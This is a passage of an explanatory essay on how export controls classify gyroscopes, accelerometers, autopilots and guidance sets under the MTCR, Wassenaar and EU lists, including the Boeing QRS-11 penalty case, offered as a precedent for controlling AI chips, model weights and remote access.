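# What export controls on guidance and control technology teach about governing general AI

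## What is guidance technology, and how do export controls work?

Guidance and control technology is the sensors, computers and software that work out where a vehicle is and steer it. It includes autopilots, inertial navigation systems and flight controllers. Because it is used in missiles as well as airliners and farm drones, governments have for decades required a licence to export much of it. Since 2022 the United States has applied the same legal framework to the chips behind general AI, meaning AI models that can be used for almost any task, and it has at times tried to extend it to the models themselves. Guidance technology is a useful precedent because officials who control its export have long faced a similar problem, which is that most buyers of the parts have civil purposes but a few are building weapons.

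### Navigation, guidance and control

Steering a vehicle automatically involves three jobs. Navigation works out where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving and which way it points. Guidance compares that with the intended path and computes a correction. Control carries out the correction by moving a rudder, a nozzle or a motor, and keeps the vehicle from tumbling. Regulators do not always separate these terms. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among supplier states to restrict missile-related exports. The MTCR (2017) *Annex Handbook*, which the US government writes for people who apply the regime's control list, defines a "guidance set" as covering both navigation and guidance.

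An inertial navigation system tracks a vehicle's movement using gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. Gyroscopes measure rotation. Some contain a spinning disk that pushes back when the vehicle turns, while others send laser light both ways round a closed path and measure how rotation shifts the pattern where the beams meet. Accelerometers measure acceleration. One common design holds a small weight still with an electromagnet, which needs more current the harder the vehicle accelerates. The computer adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get distance travelled, using the gyroscopes to work out which way each accelerometer was pointing. The system appeals to missile designers because it needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam.

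Errors in inertial navigation grow over time. Suppose the gyroscopes have drifted until the computer's estimate of level is off by a tenth of a degree. The computer then counts a small part of gravity, about 0.017 metres per second squared, as sideways acceleration. A constant false acceleration *a* gives a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds, or about 31 metres after one minute and about 3 kilometres after ten. Engineers and the regulators who write export lists therefore grade gyroscopes by drift rate, the speed at which the error in measured direction grows, in degrees per hour.

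The error of a satellite receiver (GPS or an equivalent) does not grow with time, unlike that of inertial sensors. But the receiver gives a position fix only 1 to 20 times a second, compared with 50 to 1,000 readings from the inertial sensors, and it can be jammed. Many systems therefore combine the two. Software, commonly a Kalman filter, predicts the position from the inertial readings and corrects the prediction whenever a fix arrives. The MTCR handbook notes that a missile that gets regular fixes can use less accurate gyroscopes and accelerometers, which matters for export control.

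The flight computer uses the estimated position to calculate guidance commands and sends them to the actuators, the electric motors or hydraulic rams that move parts of the vehicle. Airliners, Soviet Scud-type ballistic missiles and four-rotor camera drones all work this way.

| Job and part | Airliner | Scud-type missile | Camera drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: gyroscopes and accelerometers | Laser gyroscopes that run for a whole ocean crossing | Sensors that matter for about a minute, while the engine burns | Chip-sized sensors, mainly for balance |
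| Navigation: satellite receiver | Corrects the inertial system | None in the original design | Main source of position |
| Guidance: flight computer | Follows the route the pilots enter | Holds a preset course and shuts off the engine at the right speed | Follows waypoints or the operator's sticks |
| Control: flight computer and actuators | Hydraulic rams move the control surfaces | Vanes deflect the exhaust | Motors speed up and slow down |

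A missile must be guided precisely during the minute its engine burns, because it coasts after that, and where it lands depends almost entirely on its speed and direction when the engine stops. In the simplest case, with no air, a flat earth and a launch angle of 45 degrees, range equals *v*²/*g*, where *v* is the speed at cut-off and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 300 kilometres, *v* is about 1,700 metres per second, and an error of just one metre per second moves the point of impact by 2*v*/*g*, or roughly 350 metres. A four-rotor drone is easier to navigate than a missile but harder to control. It is unstable, so the flight controller has to adjust the motors hundreds of times a second just to hover, even when a person is flying it.

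A gyroscope works the same way whatever the buyer bolts it to, and so the technology is dual-use, the trade's word for civil goods that also have military uses. The MTCR handbook shows a Honeywell accelerometer that goes into many commercial and military navigation systems alike, and it names oil drilling, robotics, mobile phones and roller coasters among the uses of accelerometers in general. (Phones are missing from an earlier edition of the chapter, *Navigation Equipment*, which otherwise gives nearly the same list.)

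Most of those uses need far less accuracy than a missile does, but the grades overlap. An airliner's laser gyroscopes drift by roughly a hundredth of a degree per hour, well within the range that the missile list covers, and satellite fixes make up for the errors of cheaper sensors. The handbook warns that controlled and uncontrolled gyroscopes may look identical, so an inspector has to tell them apart by the calibration sheet that comes with each unit. The long testing behind that sheet is a substantial part of what makes a gyroscope good enough for a missile.

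### Where the lists come from

Export controls follow a fixed order. A government publishes a control list of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The exporter classifies its product against the list and, if the product and destination require a licence, applies for one. Officials grant or refuse it. Customs officers, investigators and prosecutors then enforce the rules against anyone who skipped a step.

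*Revising export control lists* (2018) explains that most entries on governments' control lists come from lists that groups of states agreed on decades ago, though individual states and regions add some items. The two groups that matter for guidance technology are the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The MTCR was a response to several alarming events. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants the regime much looser, lists among them Iraq's attempt to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979 and India's successful launch of a space rocket in 1980. The Reagan administration opened talks in 1982, and the seven largest Western industrial powers announced the regime on 16 April 1987. They chose to control parts as well as whole missiles because they thought a buyer with a missile programme could claim its orders were for anything from farm implements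 to medical prosthetics. The controls therefore depended on whether an item could be used in a missile, regardless of the buyer's stated purpose.

The list has two tiers. Category I covers complete rockets and drones above a set range and payload, along with their main subsystems, including the more accurate guidance sets. Exports of these items face a strong presumption of denial, so officials refuse them unless there is an exceptional reason. Category II covers most of the listed gyroscopes, accelerometers and autopilots, and governments judge these exports case by case. The only outright ban is on exporting production facilities for Category I items, because a country that acquires one becomes a supplier itself.

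The regime now has 35 members. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016. The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding" that imposes no legal obligations. It has no body that checks compliance and no secretariat, so the French foreign ministry distributes its documents. Every decision, including the admission of a new member, needs the consent of all existing members. Each government then applies the list under its own law and at its own discretion. In September 2025, for example, the US State Department announced that it would review exports of certain drones as if they were fighter aircraft rather than missiles, so the presumption of denial would no longer apply to them. It did this by reinterpreting the guidelines, which didn't require the other members' consent.

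Partners restrain one another a little through a "no-undercut" policy, which discourages them from making a sale that another partner has refused. CSIS describes the policy as a promise to refuse any item that another partner has refused, whereas MTCR itself mentions only a duty to consult first. In both versions, the policy applies only to partners. The handbook lists sixteen countries that produce controlled gyroscopes, and four of them (China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) are not partners. Non-members can follow the guidelines voluntarily, and MTCR lists Kazakhstan and Latvia among those that do.

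The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods of nearly every kind, including navigation equipment and electronics, a wider range than the MTCR, which deals with vehicles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It dates from a declaration at The Hague in December 1995 and has 42 participating states, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. To join, a state has to produce or export arms or related dual-use goods and keep them from countries whose behaviour causes concern. The arrangement is officially not directed against any state or group of states, unlike its Cold War predecessor, which existed to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc.

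The Wassenaar Arrangement has much the same legal footing as the MTCR. Its member states make decisions by consensus, and a WTO summary calls those decisions "politically binding". Privacy International, a British campaigning charity, describes the yearly routine in *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. Technical working groups argue over the entries, a plenary meeting, usually in December, adopts the new lists, and each state then writes them into national law. Each state alone decides whether to allow a particular export.

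International decisions about which goods to control take time to reach the EU's dual-use list. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission updated the list in September 2026 to match decisions that Wassenaar and two other groupings had taken during 2025. The additions included some advanced computing chips, so the export control system that governments built for goods such as gyroscopes and machine tools already covers some AI hardware.

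### From classification to enforcement

In the United States, an exporter first has to find out which department controls the item. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences. Which list an item falls under depends mostly on what it was designed for. *Unmanned Aircraft Vehicles and Systems*, Florida International University's guide for its researchers, explains that a drone specifically designed for defence usually falls under State's rules, even if a laboratory wants it for peaceful research. State's rules also cover every armed drone and flight control systems that let drones fly as a coordinated swarm. Commerce generally controls drones of civil design that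 have some military use.

The difference matters to anyone who employs foreign engineers or students. Under State's rules, no foreign national may work on a listed drone, or see its technical data, without a licence. Commerce's rules vary by country. FIU gives the example of a drone that can go to Canada without authorisation but needs it, for national security reasons, to go to Egypt. Commerce also treats releasing controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", though letting that person fly the drone does not usually count.

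Classification means matching a product to a numbered entry. For instance, a non-military drone that can stay in the air for an hour or more belongs under 9A012, the entry university researchers meet most often. Most hobby drones need no licence. A drone may also contain an autopilot or a sensor with its own entry. The exporter normally does the matching and can ask the government for a ruling in doubtful cases. There are many such cases because, as *Revising export control lists* points out, companies, regulators and other states read the same entry in different ways.

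An application mostly describes the item and the people who will have it. FIU's export office asks its researchers for the make and model of each component, including the autopilot and any payload, the flight time and carrying capacity, the names and organisations of all collaborators, the export dates, and any source code or blueprints that foreigners will need to access. It warns that review of an overseas shipment can take up to 18 months. A routine licence for a foreign colleague can take up to 60 days.

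Officials then assess the buyer. The MTCR guidelines direct them to consider the recipient country's missile and space programmes, how much the item would add to a delivery system, what the buyer intends to do with it, and whether terrorists might obtain it. If the item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the recipient's government must give assurances that the buyer will keep to the stated use and will not modify, copy or pass on the item without consent. Officials cannot settle most of these questions by checking an item's performance against a control list. Governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item when they suspect that it is going to a missile programme, which is known as a catch-all control. Many applications are for ordinary trade, and "MTCR controls are not intended to impede peaceful aerospace programmes". A licence requirement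 lets a government review an export before the goods leave.

Each state enforces its own export controls, since neither the MTCR nor Wassenaar has an enforcement body. In the United States, a wilful breach of the Commerce Department's export rules can bring up to twenty years in prison. Breaches are hard to catch because a customs officer has to recognise, for example, a controlled gyroscope in a padded box. Many pages of the MTCR handbook therefore contain photographs and notes on how each item looks as manufactured and as packaged.

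### Chips, weights and access

Export controls on general AI could apply to chips, model weights or access. Chips are the processors that do the arithmetic when a developer trains a model or a customer uses it. Like gyroscopes, they are physical goods whose performance can be measured. Model weights are the numbers set during training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Access means using a model on someone else's computers, through a website or a programming interface, so that the user receives answers but not the weights.

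The United States already licenses chip exports, and since November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Model weights are closer to guidance software, which, according to the MTCR handbook, can't be distinguished from any other file without reading its label or running it. When someone abroad uses a model remotely, only questions and answers cross the border. Which features of the older controls would work on chips, weights and remote access?

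## How do the lists decide which gyroscope, navigation system or autopilot is controlled?

The missile regime's control list defines items in three ways. Some entries set a threshold for performance that a laboratory can measure. Others depend on which vehicle the maker designed the item for. A few depend on what a complete system can do, such as how close it can bring a missile to its target. The entries below come from the 14 March 2024 version of MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex*.

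Most entries refer back to two groups of vehicles. Item 1 covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Item 19 adds those that reach 300 kilometres with a lighter load.

| Entry | Goods | Main test | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.A.3 | Accelerometers | Bias repeatable to under 1,250 millionths of *g*, and scale factor to under 1,250 parts per million | II |
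| 9.A.4 | Gyroscopes | Drift rate stable to under 0.5 degrees per hour | II |
| 9.A.5 | Accelerometers and gyroscopes | Specified to work above 100 *g* | II |
| 11.A.3 | Satellite receivers | Designed for Item 1 vehicles; or designed for aircraft and able to work above 600 metres per second, decrypt military signals or resist jamming | II |
| 9.A.1 | Flight instrument systems that include an autopilot | Designed or modified for vehicles with a range of 300 kilometres or more | II |
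| 10.A.1 | Flight control systems | Designed or modified for Item 1 vehicles | II |
| 2.A.1.d | Guidance sets | Able to bring an Item 1 vehicle within 3.33% of its range from the target | I |

### Measured performance

The gyroscope entry covers every type of gyroscope that is usable in a listed vehicle and whose drift varies by less than the half-degree limit under normal gravity. The limit is on variation because a computer can subtract a drift that is constant and known. The same limit appeared in *Item 9 Navigation Equipment*, a chapter of an older US handbook, where it also applied whatever the gyroscope's method of operation. Governments could therefore keep the wording as makers moved from spinning discs to lasers and optical fibre.

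To be covered by its entry, an accelerometer must do better than two limits, one on the repeatability of its bias and one on the repeatability of its scale factor. Bias is what the sensor reads when there is no acceleration. Scale factor is the ratio between a change in the reading and a change in the acceleration, so an error of 1,250 parts per million makes every reading wrong by an eighth of one per cent. Repeatability is how far either figure drifts from a fixed calibration over one year. A one-year measure suits missiles, which may sit in storage long after their last calibration.

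Entry 9.A.5 covers any accelerometer or gyroscope, whatever its accuracy, that is designed for navigation or guidance and specified to work above 100 *g*, an acceleration far beyond that of any aircraft with people on board. Accelerometers designed to measure vibration or shock are exempt, so the sensor that triggers a car's airbag is not listed. Entry 9.A.6 covers any complete inertial unit that uses a listed sensor, with no separate threshold for the unit itself.

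A threshold has the great advantage that two laboratories in different countries should get the same answer. In practice, few officials will repeat a test that takes a year, so they rely on the maker's figures, and the gyroscope entry itself refers to the "rated" drift. A company that wants to sell without licences can design a gyroscope that drifts by 0.6 degrees per hour, or give a better one a cautious rating. As ordinary sensors improve, a fixed threshold also covers more and more civil products, and governments have had to revise some of them.

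Careful drafting closes some of the gaps. The Annex also covers equipment for calibrating sensors, including rate tables, which turn a gyroscope at precisely known speeds. One condition for control is that the table can take sliprings, the contacts that carry power and signals to the rotating part. The entry still applies if the table is exported without them, so a seller can't avoid control by shipping the sliprings separately.

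### Why the limits sit where they do

The Annex gives no reasons for its numbers, but a short calculation shows what they amount to. A constant accelerometer error *b* produces a velocity error of *bt* and a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. At the limit, *b* is 1,250 millionths of 9.807 metres per second squared, or about 0.0123. Take 300 seconds, roughly as long as the engines of a large long-range rocket burn:

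½ × 0.0123 × 300² ≈ 550 metres

The velocity is by then wrong by 3.7 metres per second, which goes on carrying the missile off course after the engines stop.

The position error caused by gyroscope drift grows with the cube of time, because the error in the computed level direction also grows. In level flight, a drift of ω radians per second produces a position error of *g*ω*t*³/6 after *t* seconds. A drift of half a degree per hour therefore causes an error of about 110 metres after 300 seconds. The error would be correspondingly larger for a rocket accelerating at several *g*.

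These figures show the scale of the error but are not predictions of where a missile would land. They leave out errors in the starting position, vibration, wind and the timing of engine cut-off. They also leave out satellite fixes and other outside corrections, which can remove most of the accumulated error. An error of several hundred metres would spoil most conventional attacks but would matter much less for a nuclear weapon aimed at a city, the kind of attack the regime was set up to prevent.

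Over a shorter burn, scale factor matters more than bias, which is a good reason for the entry to have two limits. The engine of the simplified 300-kilometre missile from the previous section burns for about a minute and brings it to 1,700 metres per second. Each metre per second of error at cut-off moves the point of impact by roughly 350 metres. A bias at the limit contributes 0.74 metres per second, or about 260 metres on the ground. A scale-factor error at the limit contributes about 2.1 metres per second, or about 740 metres.

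An airliner needs better gyroscopes than this missile does because it has to navigate for hours. One degree of arc on the earth's surface is about 111 kilometres, so over a long flight, a gyroscope drifting at half a degree per hour would put an uncorrected inertial system off by roughly 55 kilometres for every hour of flight. Airliner gyroscopes typically drift by a hundredth of a degree per hour, which reduces the error to about one kilometre for every hour. No drift limit can therefore cover the missile's gyroscope without also covering the airliner's.

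Satellite receivers for airliners are easier to separate from those for missiles, at least ballistic ones. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second. In the same simplified setting, a rocket that never exceeds 600 metres per second can travel only about 37 kilometres. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres has to fly much faster, so a receiver that stops working at 600 metres per second is little use to it when guidance matters most. The speed limit doesn't restrict receivers for cruise missiles and propeller-driven drones, most of which fly no faster than an airliner. For those, the receiver entry has to rely on its other tests, two of which, military decryption and resistance to jamming, don't apply to equipment designed for civil or safety-of-life satellite services.

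### What the maker designed the item for

The main entry for flight controls covers hydraulic, mechanical, electro-optical and electromechanical flight control systems, including fly-by-wire, if their makers designed or modified them for Item 1 vehicles. It contains no numbers, and a numerical threshold would be hard to choose. A system that moves the control surfaces of a business jet does much the same job as one that moves the fins of a large cruise missile, and the jet's may well be more capable. Only the servo valves inside such systems must also meet a measurable condition to be controlled, which is that their makers designed them to work in vibration above 10 *g*, averaged over a stated band of frequencies.

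How much a purpose test catches depends on a few words that the MTCR Annex defines with some care:

- "Specially designed" is the narrowest. A part specially designed for a missile is one that "has no other function or use".
- "Designed or modified" covers a part that development or later changes have made fit for a particular application, even if it has other uses. The Annex gives the example of a titanium-coated pump, designed for a missile, that can also move corrosive fluids other than propellants.
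- "Usable in" is the broadest. The part only has to be suitable, and nobody need ever have intended it for a missile. Any memory circuit built to military specification counts as capable of working in a guidance system.

Suppose a company develops a general-purpose flight computer and a missile programme buys one. Under the first wording, the computer is not controlled, because it has plenty of other uses. Under the second, it is probably not controlled either, as long as the company never adapted it for a listed vehicle. Under the third, "usable in", it could be controlled from the day it went on sale. The drafters mostly pair "usable in" with a performance threshold, as they do for accelerometers and gyroscopes, because the phrase alone would cover an enormous range of ordinary electronics.

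An item can also be exempt because of its purpose. The accelerometer entry exempts sensors specially designed for measuring while drilling oil wells. Gyroscope makers need machines that balance small, fast rotors, and the entry for these machines exempts those designed or modified for dental or other medical equipment. A threshold alone would have controlled some of these products, and the drafters evidently preferred to exempt harmless uses by name rather than change the threshold for everyone.

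Purpose tests last longer than thresholds. A flight control system designed for a cruise missile meets the same description however fast its processor is, so the entry doesn't need updating when electronics improve. The drawback is that the test depends on the maker's design records. Two identical products can have different legal status because one company wrote "cruise missile" in its specification and the other wrote "aircraft", and an official who doubts the paperwork can't check it by measuring the product. A company can also avoid the control by keeping a product general from the start and leaving the buyer to adapt it.

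Coverage also depends on which vehicles an entry refers to. The equipment entries in Item 10 refer only to Item 1 vehicles, which can carry a 500-kilogram payload. They therefore don't cover the flight controls of a drone that carries 50 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres, though such a drone could do considerable damage. Entry 9.A.1 partly fills this gap by covering flight instrument systems with autopilots for any vehicle that can travel 300 kilometres.

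### What the complete system can do

A guidance set measures position and velocity, works out a correction and sends commands to the flight controls. The MTCR Annex covers sets that are usable in Item 1 vehicles and can achieve a "system accuracy" of 3.33% of range or better. Accuracy is measured as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the payloads land. The threshold is a CEP of 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres and about 33 kilometres at a range of 1,000, which is very loose for anything but a weapon of mass destruction.

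Guidance sets are in Category I, along with rocket stages, large rocket engines, re-entry vehicles and the mechanisms that arm a warhead. These are complete subsystems, and a country that buys one skips most of the work of developing it. A gyroscope, which is in Category II, saves much less work, since the buyer still has to combine it with other sensors, write the software and test the result. It also has many more legitimate buyers. According to the MTCR handbook, governments have more flexibility with Category II, and most of the items in it have uses other than delivering weapons of mass destruction.

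Governments apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I exports "regardless of their purpose". To make an exception, a government must obtain binding undertakings from the recipient's government and take responsibility itself for ensuring that the item is used only as stated. Officials review Category II applications case by case, without that presumption unless they conclude that the item is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

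Governments have some discretion in how they apply the categories. They may treat a guidance set as Category II if its maker designed it for crewed aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 kilometres, provided that the exporter supplies end-use statements and the quantity fits that use. A government can also change how it reviews Category I items, which are the most sensitive. On 3 January 2025 President Biden directed US agencies to allow more flexible case-by-case review for certain Category I exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

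Tests of this kind follow the danger more closely than the others, because governments worry about whether a missile can reach its target, whatever parts it contains. They are also harder to evade by writing specifications cleverly. The Annex defines a vehicle's range as the distance it can travel with full tanks on its most efficient flight path, regardless of operating restrictions or the reach of its data link. A drone with fuel for 400 kilometres counts as a 400-kilometre drone even if its radio loses contact after 20. Officials must also consider the trade-off between payload and range. A rocket advertised as carrying 600 kilograms for 280 kilometres might well carry 500 kilograms for 300, so the advertised figures wouldn't settle how it is classified.

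A test written for a whole system is hard to apply to a part. Circular error probable describes a particular missile and depends on the airframe, the engine and how cleanly the thrust stops, as well as on the guidance, so a guidance set on its own doesn't have one. An exporter who has never seen the missile would have to guess or simulate the figure. A sensor maker would find the test even harder to apply, because a system's accuracy can't be divided into shares for each component.

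The component limits do not follow from the system limit either. In the simplified 300-kilometre case, an accelerometer at the Category II limits contributes errors of 260 and 740 metres, while the Category I test allows 10 kilometres. A guidance set could therefore meet the Category I test with sensors considerably worse than any that Item 9 covers. Even if none of the parts is on the list, an exporter still has to check whether the assembled set is controlled.

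In entry 9.A.7, the drafters mixed methods to avoid this problem. The entry covers integrated navigation systems, which typically combine inertial sensors with outside fixes from satellites or radar. It applies only if the system is accurate to a CEP of 200 metres or better. CEP here describes the navigation measurement rather than the missile's impact, so the system can be tested without the missile. Since satellite fixes make 200 metres easy to achieve, the entry is also limited to systems designed or modified for vehicles with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

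### The same sensors on the Wassenaar and EU lists

The EU merges the lists of several regimes into one, so exporters in Europe see the missile entries in a different form. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November 2025. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists the MTCR Annex of March 2024 as a source of the changes, so that version took about 20 months to reach the EU list. A newer EU list took effect on 20 November 2026, and the main additions that the software company AEB highlights in *Check your material master* (2026) include no navigation equipment. Britain also keeps a merged list, and the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) prints a letter beneath each classification that comes from a regime, with M for the missile regime and W for Wassenaar.

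The EU list has two entries for accelerometers. Entry 7A101 carries over the missile regime's test, while 7A001 comes from Wassenaar and sets different limits depending on how much acceleration the sensor can take. The wording of 7A001 is in *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), which Britain still applies in amended form.

| | Missile test (MTCR 9.A.3, EU 7A101) | Wassenaar test (EU 7A001), sensor specified for up to 15 *g* | Wassenaar test (EU 7A001), sensor specified for 15 to 100 *g* |
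|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, in millionths of *g* | Under 1,250 | Under 130 | Under 1,250 |
| Scale factor, in parts per million | Under 1,250 | Under 130 | Under 1,250 |
| Limits the sensor must beat | Both | Either | Both |
| Must suit a missile or long-range drone? | Yes | No | No |

For sensors that work only at low accelerations, Wassenaar's limit is almost ten times as strict as the missile entry's, but each entry covers some sensors that the other doesn't. Suppose an accelerometer designed for inertial navigation is specified for up to 10 *g* and has a bias of 500 millionths of *g* and a scale factor of 500 parts per million. Wassenaar's entry doesn't control it, but the missile entry does if it would suit a cruise missile. If the bias were instead 100 millionths of *g* and the scale factor 2,000 parts per million, the scale factor would exclude it from the missile entry, but the bias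 alone would bring it under Wassenaar's.

Wassenaar's entry has no missile condition, so it can cover a sensor used in ships or tanks. Without that condition, the drafters had to rely more on the numerical threshold to narrow the entry. The EU's gyroscope entry, 7A002, is similar in form and applies to a gyroscope or angular rate sensor that meets any one of several technical tests. For sensors specified above 100 *g*, the accelerometer entry is close to the missile regime's and again requires the sensor to be designed for navigation or guidance.

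Governments outside the two regimes also use these definitions. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 7—Navigation and Avionics* has the same accelerometer wording and the same limit of 130, although China belongs to neither regime. A numerical definition is easy to copy into another country's law, but officials there may not refuse the same sales.

### Three invented products

A phone-grade motion sensor is the easiest to classify. Suppose its accelerometer has a bias that wanders by 20,000 millionths of *g* and a scale factor that varies by 1%, and its gyroscope drifts by 20 degrees per hour. The maker specifies the sensor for up to 16 *g* and designed it to detect which way up the phone is.

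1. The accelerometer misses the limit for bias by a factor of 16 and the limit for scale factor by a factor of 8. It wasn't designed for navigation either, so 9.A.3 doesn't apply.
2. The gyroscope drifts 40 times too fast for 9.A.4.
3. At 16 *g*, neither sensor comes near the 100 *g* in 9.A.5.
4. With no listed sensor inside, the chip isn't a listed inertial unit under 9.A.6.

The chip is also outside the Wassenaar limits for accelerometers, so its maker does not need a licence under these entries to export it. A catch-all control can still apply if the authorities tell the exporter that the chip may be intended for a missile programme. An exporter who already knows this must notify the authorities.

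The result is very different for an airliner's navigation unit. Suppose the unit has three laser gyroscopes that drift by 0.01 degrees per hour and three accelerometers with a bias of 50 millionths of *g* and a scale factor of 100 parts per million.

1. The gyroscopes are 50 times better than the limit in 9.A.4. They are also usable in a listed vehicle, since "usable" requires no adaptation.
2. The accelerometers were designed for inertial navigation and beat both limits in 9.A.3.
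3. The box therefore falls under 9.A.6 as an inertial reference system.
4. Entry 9.A.7 doesn't apply, despite the box's excellent accuracy, because its maker designed it for an airliner.
5. It isn't a guidance set, because it reports position and leaves the steering to other equipment.

The product therefore falls in Category II and is reviewed case by case, even though nobody disputes its purpose. The rules are more generous for a unit already installed in an aircraft. If the maker added a computer that steered the aircraft, the combined product could meet the definition of a guidance set, and it would then stay in Category II only under the exception for crewed aircraft.

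The lists are hardest to apply to the cheapest products that can steer anything. One example is a drone autopilot made up of a small circuit board with phone-grade sensors, a civil satellite receiver that cuts out at 500 metres per second, and a processor. Its maker designed it for a mapping drone that carries 2 kilograms for 40 kilometres.

1. The sensors fail every threshold in Item 9, as before.
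2. The receiver is for airborne use, but it is too slow for 11.A.3 and has neither military decryption nor protection against jamming.
3. Entries 9.A.1 and 10.A.1 cover autopilots and flight controls for much larger or longer-ranged vehicles, and nobody designed or modified this board for one.
4. That leaves the guidance-set entry. The board measures position, computes corrections and sends commands, which is what a guidance set does. With satellite fixes it could be accurate to within a few metres, against the 10 kilometres that the entry allows at 300 kilometres.

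The board's classification now depends on whether it is "usable in" a vehicle that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A strict official could point out that the definition requires no adaptation. The maker could answer that the board must be suitable, and that one built for a 2-kilogram payload can't drive the actuators of a large cruise missile or survive its vibration. On the strict reading, a part that hobbyists buy would be in Category I, with a strong presumption of denial. Governments evidently don't read the entry that way, since most hobby drones need no licence, but the text gives little guidance on where suitability begins.

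If the maker later adapts the board's software for a drone that flies 400 kilometres, entry 9.A.1 is likely to apply because the maker has modified the autopilot for a listed vehicle, even though the sensors, receiver and processor are unchanged.

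## What happens when a controlled sensor is built into a civil product?

Gyroscopes on the control list often cross borders inside airliners, survey instruments and other products. The list covers the gyroscope, but other rules decide whether the product containing it also needs a licence. A government can keep controlling the part wherever it ends up, or stop once it is built into something harmless. The United States took the first approach with a small gyroscope chip called the QRS-11, and moved towards the second after a long dispute with Boeing.

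### A missile part in the cockpit

The QRS-11 was about an inch across and sold for less than $2,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine*. The California company BEI Technologies made it, and the French firm Thales put it into a standby instrument for several Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer aircraft, as FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners* describes. On Boeing's jets, each instrument contained three of the chips, which together gave the pilots a backup reading of yaw, roll and pitch.

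The chip also went into the guidance system of the Maverick missile. On 30 July 1993 the State Department ruled that the chip had "significant military utility", which put it on the munitions list. Accounts differ on which use came first. FlightGlobal reports that BEI developed the chip for commercial customers, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016) describes the sensors as originally military.

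A State Department policy paper, *Items Subject to the Jurisdiction of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, explains that an item's status is fixed when it is made and lasts through any later use, civil or military, unless the department rules otherwise. A listed part therefore stays controlled when it is built into a civil product, which exporters call the see-through rule. The department says that a component inside a larger system does "not lose its identity", in guidance quoted by Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020).

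Under State's reading, the Thales instrument was a military item, and so was any airliner that carried it, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) explains. Three chips cost at most $6,000, about one ten-thousandth of the price of a $60 million jet, but State's rules had no minimum share below which a listed part could be ignored.

### Ninety-four airliners

Boeing began fitting the instrument in 2000. According to the State Department's draft charges, as summarised in AFP's *Boeing Facing Possible US Charges Over Aircraft Sales* (2005), Thales told Boeing that year that it needed an export licence. AFP adds that such a system needs a new licence each time it moves to another country, which is awkward for equipment on an airliner. Exporting to China was harder still, because sanctions dating from the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 barred military exports there unless the White House granted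 a waiver.

The State Department learned of the exports in 2003 and told Boeing to stop. Boeing's lawyers advised that the department had no jurisdiction over the aircraft, and in August the company wrote to say so and kept exporting. According to *Prudence a Necessity on Export Control Issues* (2005), an account of the case by the law firm Barnes Richardson, executives of China Southern Airlines came to Seattle in September to collect two 737s and learned that the aircraft needed a presidential waiver. President Bush signed one after Boeing lobbied for it.

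The dispute continued after the waiver. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2004) that the department had approved the transfer orally while Hurricane Isabel was disrupting government work. Two senior members of Congress, Henry Hyde and Tom Lantos, objected that Boeing still needed a licence and that China should have promised not to divert the chips to military use. In November 2003 Boeing and its rival Airbus jointly petitioned Secretary of State Colin Powell for a solution. Airbus had the same problem because the munitions controls still applied to the American chip when it was built into European aircraft.

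State's charges covered 94 jets that Boeing had exported between 2000 and 2003, 19 of them to China. Boeing had acknowledged 96 aircraft and 27 spare instruments, according to 2005 press reports. The department also accused the company of false statements, because Boeing managers had declared on shipping documents that no licence was required. In *BOING! State Department May Hit Boeing for 47 LARGE*, the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis (2005) read the case as less about the chip than about Boeing's alleged "blatant disregard" for the department's authority. By then State had given up control of chips installed in standby instruments.

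Boeing settled on 28 March 2006 for $15 million, against a maximum of $43 million. Gibson Dunn counts the fine among the largest that a company had paid for breaking the munitions rules. It was about $160,000 per aircraft, more than 25 times the value of the chips on board. Boeing also had to appoint an outside compliance officer for two years and pay for an external audit. It accepted State's authority to decide what counts as a defence item, but under the agreement it "neither admits nor denies" the allegations, a phrase that Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kid Gloves* (2006) quotes with disapproval.

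Two instrument makers, Goodrich and L-3 Communications, settled a related case for $7 million. State alleged that they had exported products containing the chip without licences and had left important facts out of a request for a ruling on which department controlled one of these products. Goodrich was to pay $1.25 million and L-3 $2 million, and the companies were to spend the remaining $3.75 million on improving their compliance, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties* (2006).

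### Would anyone take an airliner apart for its gyroscopes?

Defence Department officials feared that China would remove the chips and put them in its own missiles or copy the design. They also thought the chips could reveal details of American guidance systems that would help China counter them.

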